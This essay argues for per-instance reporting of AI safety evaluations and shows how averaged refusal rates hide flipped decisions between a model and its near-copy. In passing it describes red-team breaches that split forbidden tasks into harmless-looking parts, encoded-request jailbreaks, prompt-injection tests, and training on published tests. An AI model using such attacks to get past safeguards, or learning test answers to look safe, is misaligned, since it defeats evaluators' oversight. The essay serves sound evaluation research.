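An upper bound on harmful flips still describes a whole group of requests. In *per-instance reporting*, a developer gives reviewers or the public the outcome of every test case as well as the averages. This takes extra work and can expose dangerous prompts, so a developer needs to know when an average is enough.

### The argument for reporting only averages

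Let *pᵢ* be the chance that a model wrongly complies with request *i*, and *cᵢ* the harm if it does. Then:

expected harm = Σ *pᵢcᵢ*

If every wrong response does the same harm *c*, expected harm equals *c* × number of requests × average compliance rate, regardless of which requests the model answers. In the worked example, the reference model and its copy each comply with 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts, so their expected harm is the same despite the 60 flips.

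This argument assumes that harms add up, so that the harm from one response doesn't depend on any other decision. It also assumes that all wrong responses are equally bad and that it doesn't matter who is harmed. For a service where the only concern is rude jokes, these assumptions may be close enough to the truth.

### Where the assumptions fail

#### Unequal harm

Two models can make the same number of mistakes even though one model's mistakes are much more serious. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. Burnell told VentureBeat, in *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, that ChatGPT's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam is similarly incomplete, because the tasks it failed might be important or common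 ones.

Separate averages for each severity group solve much of this problem, but they work less well when harm varies widely within a group or when reviewers disagree with the developer's grouping. Individual results let reviewers regroup the cases themselves.

#### Decisions that others rely on

Two models with the same refusal rate can cause different amounts of harm if someone has planned around the reference model's decisions. Suppose an operator finds the 50 prompts that the reference model answers and adds a filter that blocks exactly those, so no harmful answer reaches a user. The operator then switches to the copy, which also answers 50 of the prompts. The filter blocks the 20 that both models answer, but users now receive harmful answers to the other 30, even though both models refuse 95% of the prompts.

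A doctor who has learned which of a model's answers to double-check has the same problem after an update.

#### Users who try again

An average also doesn't show how much a user can obtain by retrying. Suppose two models each comply with 1% of attempts across 1,000 prompts. Model A has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the prompt, while Model B always complies with the same ten prompts and never with the rest.

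| Attempts per prompt | Prompts that model A answers at least once | Prompts that model B answers at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 96 | 10 |
| 100 | 634 | 10 |

Some developers already measure repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. The average chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

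Users may also be able to retry a prompt on another version. If the operator keeps the reference model running beside the copy, a user who tries both can get answers to 80 of the 1,000 prompts instead of 50, and all 30 extra answers come from flips.

#### Fairness between people

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that classified faces by gender with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, their co-author Anthony Cohn warns that an accurate model for credit card applications could hide a similar bias.

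Averages for each group would reveal such a bias, but not a change in who gets rejected within a group. Suppose a lender's old and new models each reject 100 of 1,000 applicants in every group, but in each group the new model rejects 40 people the old one approved and approves 40 the old one rejected. If the new model is more accurate, the newly rejected applicants may have little reason to complain. But if the two models are equally accurate, those rejections depend on an arbitrary choice between models, and the group averages don't show this.

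### When the average is the right target

A polling company that simulates survey respondents with a language model wants the right share of people to give each answer. It doesn't need to predict what any one person would say, and better individual predictions can even make the shares less accurate. Suppose 50 of 100 people would answer yes and 50 would answer no:

| | People predicted to say yes | Individual answers predicted correctly | Error in the share saying yes |
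|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation A | 50, of whom 30 really would | 60 | 0 points |
| Simulation B | 80, of whom 50 really would | 70 | 30 points |

Simulation B is better at predicting individuals but useless as a poll.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) reports a milder conflict in real data. Three models predicted how 340 people in a 2022 US survey had answered two questions about vaccines, based on six facts about each person, such as age and political party. On the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, prompts written like a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual answers by 0.046 on weighted Cohen's kappa. But they also moved the predicted distribution of answers further from the real one, by 0.036 answer categories on average.

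This conflict was unusual. Across all models, questions and prompt changes, 17 comparisons showed a clear change in fit to the population, and 15 of those were improvements. Claude's agreement, as measured by kappa, rose only because the average and spread of its predictions changed, even though its squared errors grew slightly.

High individual agreement doesn't guarantee a stable average either. When Huang and Lee changed only how the prompt described family income, 80 to 95% of the predictions stayed the same. But on the question of whether vaccines are safe, one such change made GPT-5.4-mini's distribution of predicted answers less accurate and Claude's more accurate.

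#### When the old model was often wrong

The flip rate is a poor measure of safety if the reference model made many mistakes. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Mistral-7B refused only 38 of 100 harmful requests in plain text, so a successor that refused all 100 would have a flip rate of 62%, with no harmful flips.

Such a model also has few refusals to test. Even if a successor still refused all 38 prompts, its true rate of lost refusals could be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. The developer should instead judge the new model against the correct decision for each prompt.

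The choice of prompts can make this problem worse. OpenAI built some of its hardest tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose a model fails each of many prompts half the time, and a tester runs each prompt once and keeps only those the model failed. If the same model runs again, it will succeed on about half of them without having improved. A new model's score can rise for the same reason, and the test can reveal few new failures because it contains few prompts that the old model handled well.

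### Conditions for per-instance reporting

A developer can calculate how much the averages leave open. Suppose a changed model loses *L* refusals and gains *G* on harmful prompts, and a wrong answer to one of these prompts does between *c*ₗₒ and *c*ₕᵢ of harm. Then:

*L* × *c*ₗₒ − *G* × *c*ₕᵢ ≤ change in harm ≤ *L* × *c*ₕᵢ − *G* × *c*ₗₒ

The two limits differ by (*L* + *G*) × (*c*ₕᵢ − *c*ₗₒ), which is the number of flips times the range of costs. If either factor is zero, readers need only the net change.

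| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Harm per wrong answer | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 to 100 | −297 to +297 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 to 100 | −2,970 to +2,970 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 to 100 | +60 to +6,000 |

In the last row, all the flips go one way, so the refusal rate at least shows that the model got worse. In the third row, the refusal rate doesn't change, but harm could have risen or fallen a lot. The limits are extreme cases, and sorting the flips by severity narrows the range between those limits.

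The case for per-instance reporting is therefore strongest under these conditions:

- **The changed model is a near-copy that inherits the original's approval.** A test of the original is good evidence about the copy only where the two decide alike.
- **The stakes are high or unequal.** One wrong answer could do great harm, or the harm varies widely among the prompts that flipped.
- **Flips are well above both the net change and the noise floor.** Many real changes have then cancelled out.

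A developer has to count the flips to check the last condition. Counting them requires only the paired results, so it makes sense to publish the counts for every near-copy and to release the individual cases when all these conditions hold. For critical requests, reviewers should see every lost refusal, however few there are.

The first condition is usually not met for a new generation of models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 in its safety evaluations. But Anthropic had run those evaluations on Opus 5 itself, so the decision to release the model didn't depend on Opus 5 making the same decisions as Opus 4.8.

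### What a report should contain

The report should start with the two-by-two table of refusals and compliance, with a separate table for each severity group. Harmful flips need their own count. Behind these tables there should be a record for each case, like these invented ones:

| Case | Group | Right decision | Reference model complied | Changed model complied | Reviewers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
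| 0412 | Critical misuse | Refuse | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 | Harmful flip |
| 0413 | Minor misuse | Refuse | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | No clear change |
| 0414 | Emergency | Help | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Harmful flip |
| 0415 | Borderline | Either | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Real change, not harmful |

If each model had given only one response, case 0413 could easily have looked like a flip, and case 0412 might have looked unchanged. The record should also include the judge's label for each response, the judge's version and instructions, and any label that a human reviewer corrected.

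The report also has to describe exactly how the models ran, including the number format, software, batch settings, temperature and any instructions or filters around the model. Instructions alone can change the results considerably. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model with the same weights responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without added instructions and to 99.53% with the instructions used in the company's chat service.

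Test settings can also change individual answers. Singh kept one small model fixed and changed only the test configuration. The five alternative configurations flipped between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many answers as quantization did on average. Large developers can also misconfigure tests. A misconfigured evaluation led OpenAI to correct GPT-6 Astra's health scores less than three weeks after publishing its report on the model.

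#### Singh's five-line standard

Singh proposes a minimum report for any claim that a compressed model matches its original:

1. Declare a tolerance.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that tolerance.
3. Report the flip rate beside the net change.
4. Compare the number of test questions with the number required.
5. Release the result for every question.

To show what this adds, he reports one comparison twice, using the two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 on mathematical word problems:

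| | Usual report | Report under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | None | 2 points |
| Net change | −0.58 points | −0.58 points, with a 95% interval from −2.24 to +1.34 |
| Flip rate | None | 17.66% |
| Test size | 1,000 problems | 1,000 problems, of 2,730 required |
| Individual results | None | Released |

The fuller report needed no new experiment, but it doesn't quite meet the standard because Singh doesn't say whether this comparison passed an equivalence test.

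The standard suits accuracy better than safety because it counts every flip equally and its tolerance limits only the net change. A safety report also has to include the severity groups, the harmful directions of change, the repeated responses and the checks on the judge. The standard's last line, on providing individual results, may be the most useful because outsiders can use those results to calculate most of the rest themselves. No source in Singh's audit had fully met it.

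### What researchers lose without case records

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows the cost of not keeping individual results. It tests four models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, in three forms:

- **Plain:** the request as written.
- **Template:** the request inside a text that announces an encoding, with nothing actually encoded.
- **Encoded:** the same template, with letters in the request replaced by characters that look like them.

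The researchers wanted to know why models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For Tülu 3, the gap between the refusal rates on the two kinds shrank by 37 percentage points. The template accounted for 28 of these, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the other 9 were due to the characters or to chance.

A paired comparison might have settled this, since every form used the same requests. But the researchers kept the verdicts on individual requests only for the encoded form, so they had to treat the three forms as separate samples. They list this among the defects of their study and say that their margins of error are wider than necessary, which nobody can correct using only the averages.

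One conclusion changed when the researchers had individual verdicts. The models refused between 91% and 99% of the encoded harmful requests. Treating the four results as independent, the researchers calculated a 12% chance that identical models would differ this much. The individual verdicts showed which requests were hard for all the models, and accounting for this lowered the chance to 3%. The difference between the models had looked like noise, but it was probably real, though small.

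### Objections to releasing individual cases

#### Dangerous prompts

A list of dangerous requests that a model answers is also a guide for attackers, which is a good reason not to publish the text. The developer can still publish the counts, show the text to vetted reviewers, and describe sensitive cases without giving instructions. Anthropic describes 11 possible breaches of its safeguards this way, all reported by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. In ten of them, the testers had split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. Four of these led to a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker model.

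The developer can also replace each prompt with a *hash*, a short code calculated from its text. The same prompt always produces the same code, so readers can match cases across versions and notice if the developer has changed the test set. Singh couldn't republish the documents he had audited, so he released a hash of each file and a script for retrieving the originals.

Hashing doesn't hide well-known prompts, because anyone can hash a public test set and look for matches. The developer can prevent this by including a secret key in the hash and sharing the key only with reviewers. Readers without the text can recount the decisions that flipped but can't check the labels, so someone outside the company still has to read the responses.

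#### Privacy

Some of the best test prompts come from real conversations. OpenAI uses examples from its own services, and publishing them could expose users even with their names removed. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy prevents developers from releasing some results, but point out that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing data despite considerable privacy problems. For many purposes, readers need only the outcomes and severity groups, not the conversations.

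#### Training on published tests

If developers train on published prompts, later models may learn the right decisions for those prompts without becoming safer in general. Evaluators can avoid this by withholding the prompts' text or by keeping a second set of prompts private. In one of its tests of known attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data.

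This objection is weakest for quantized near-copies. Quantization usually involves no training on refusals, so a copy has little opportunity to learn the answers. Some methods do use a sample of text to tune the compression, and the developer has to keep the test prompts out of that sample.

#### Cost and misuse of the results

Singh estimates that the results for a few thousand questions take up a few megabytes, so storing them costs almost nothing. Generating and checking the responses costs more. Sampling 20 responses per prompt from each of two models on 1,000 prompts produces 40,000 responses, and people have to read the suspicious ones. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 programming tasks for one part of its report on GPT-6 Astra, so a large developer can afford this. A volunteer who publishes compressed models probably can't, but could repeat only the prompts whose results flipped in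 a first run.

Burnell and colleagues also note that cleaning and documenting results takes work. Many researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery first. These fears are understandable, but finding flaws is one of the main reasons to release safety results.

Readers could also search thousands of cases until they find an alarming pattern that arose by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

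### What developers publish now

Burnell and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers release every recorded result for each system on each test case, with information about the case. They also asked for breakdowns by relevant features and for tests that vary those features systematically. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. As a precedent, they point to the HELM benchmark for language models, whose developers released individual results for a variety of models.

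Recent reports from two leading companies still present their main safety results as averages. Anthropic reports the share of harmless responses to single harmful requests, which fell from 97.09% for Claude Mythos 5 to 94.67% for Mythos 5.1 without added instructions. If both models answered the same prompts once, between 2.4% and 5.3% of them went from a harmless response to a harmful one, and paired results for each prompt would give the exact figure.

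Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts in each area and summarised how the new model differed from the old one. In one example, the model refused to name an injection dose but then gave specific details about making the injection safer. Such examples help readers understand a failure, but they don't show how many decisions changed.

OpenAI reports safety rates by category. When it compared two models on the same programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. For every 100 flags the older model received, 53 could have disappeared with no new ones appearing, or 80 could have disappeared and 27 new ones appeared. The second case would deserve more attention because the new flags could concern failures the older model never had.

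OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that it found in earlier testing, which is close to a case-by-case comparison. But readers can't make their own comparison from successive reports. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test sets change.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that journals and funding agencies require results for individual cases. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Study*, their co-author Melanie Mitchell acknowledges that publication rules have limited reach because so much AI development happens in companies. She suggests that the next step could be regulatory approval like that for medical products. Customers could also ask for these individual results before they accept a compressed model in place of the one they approved.
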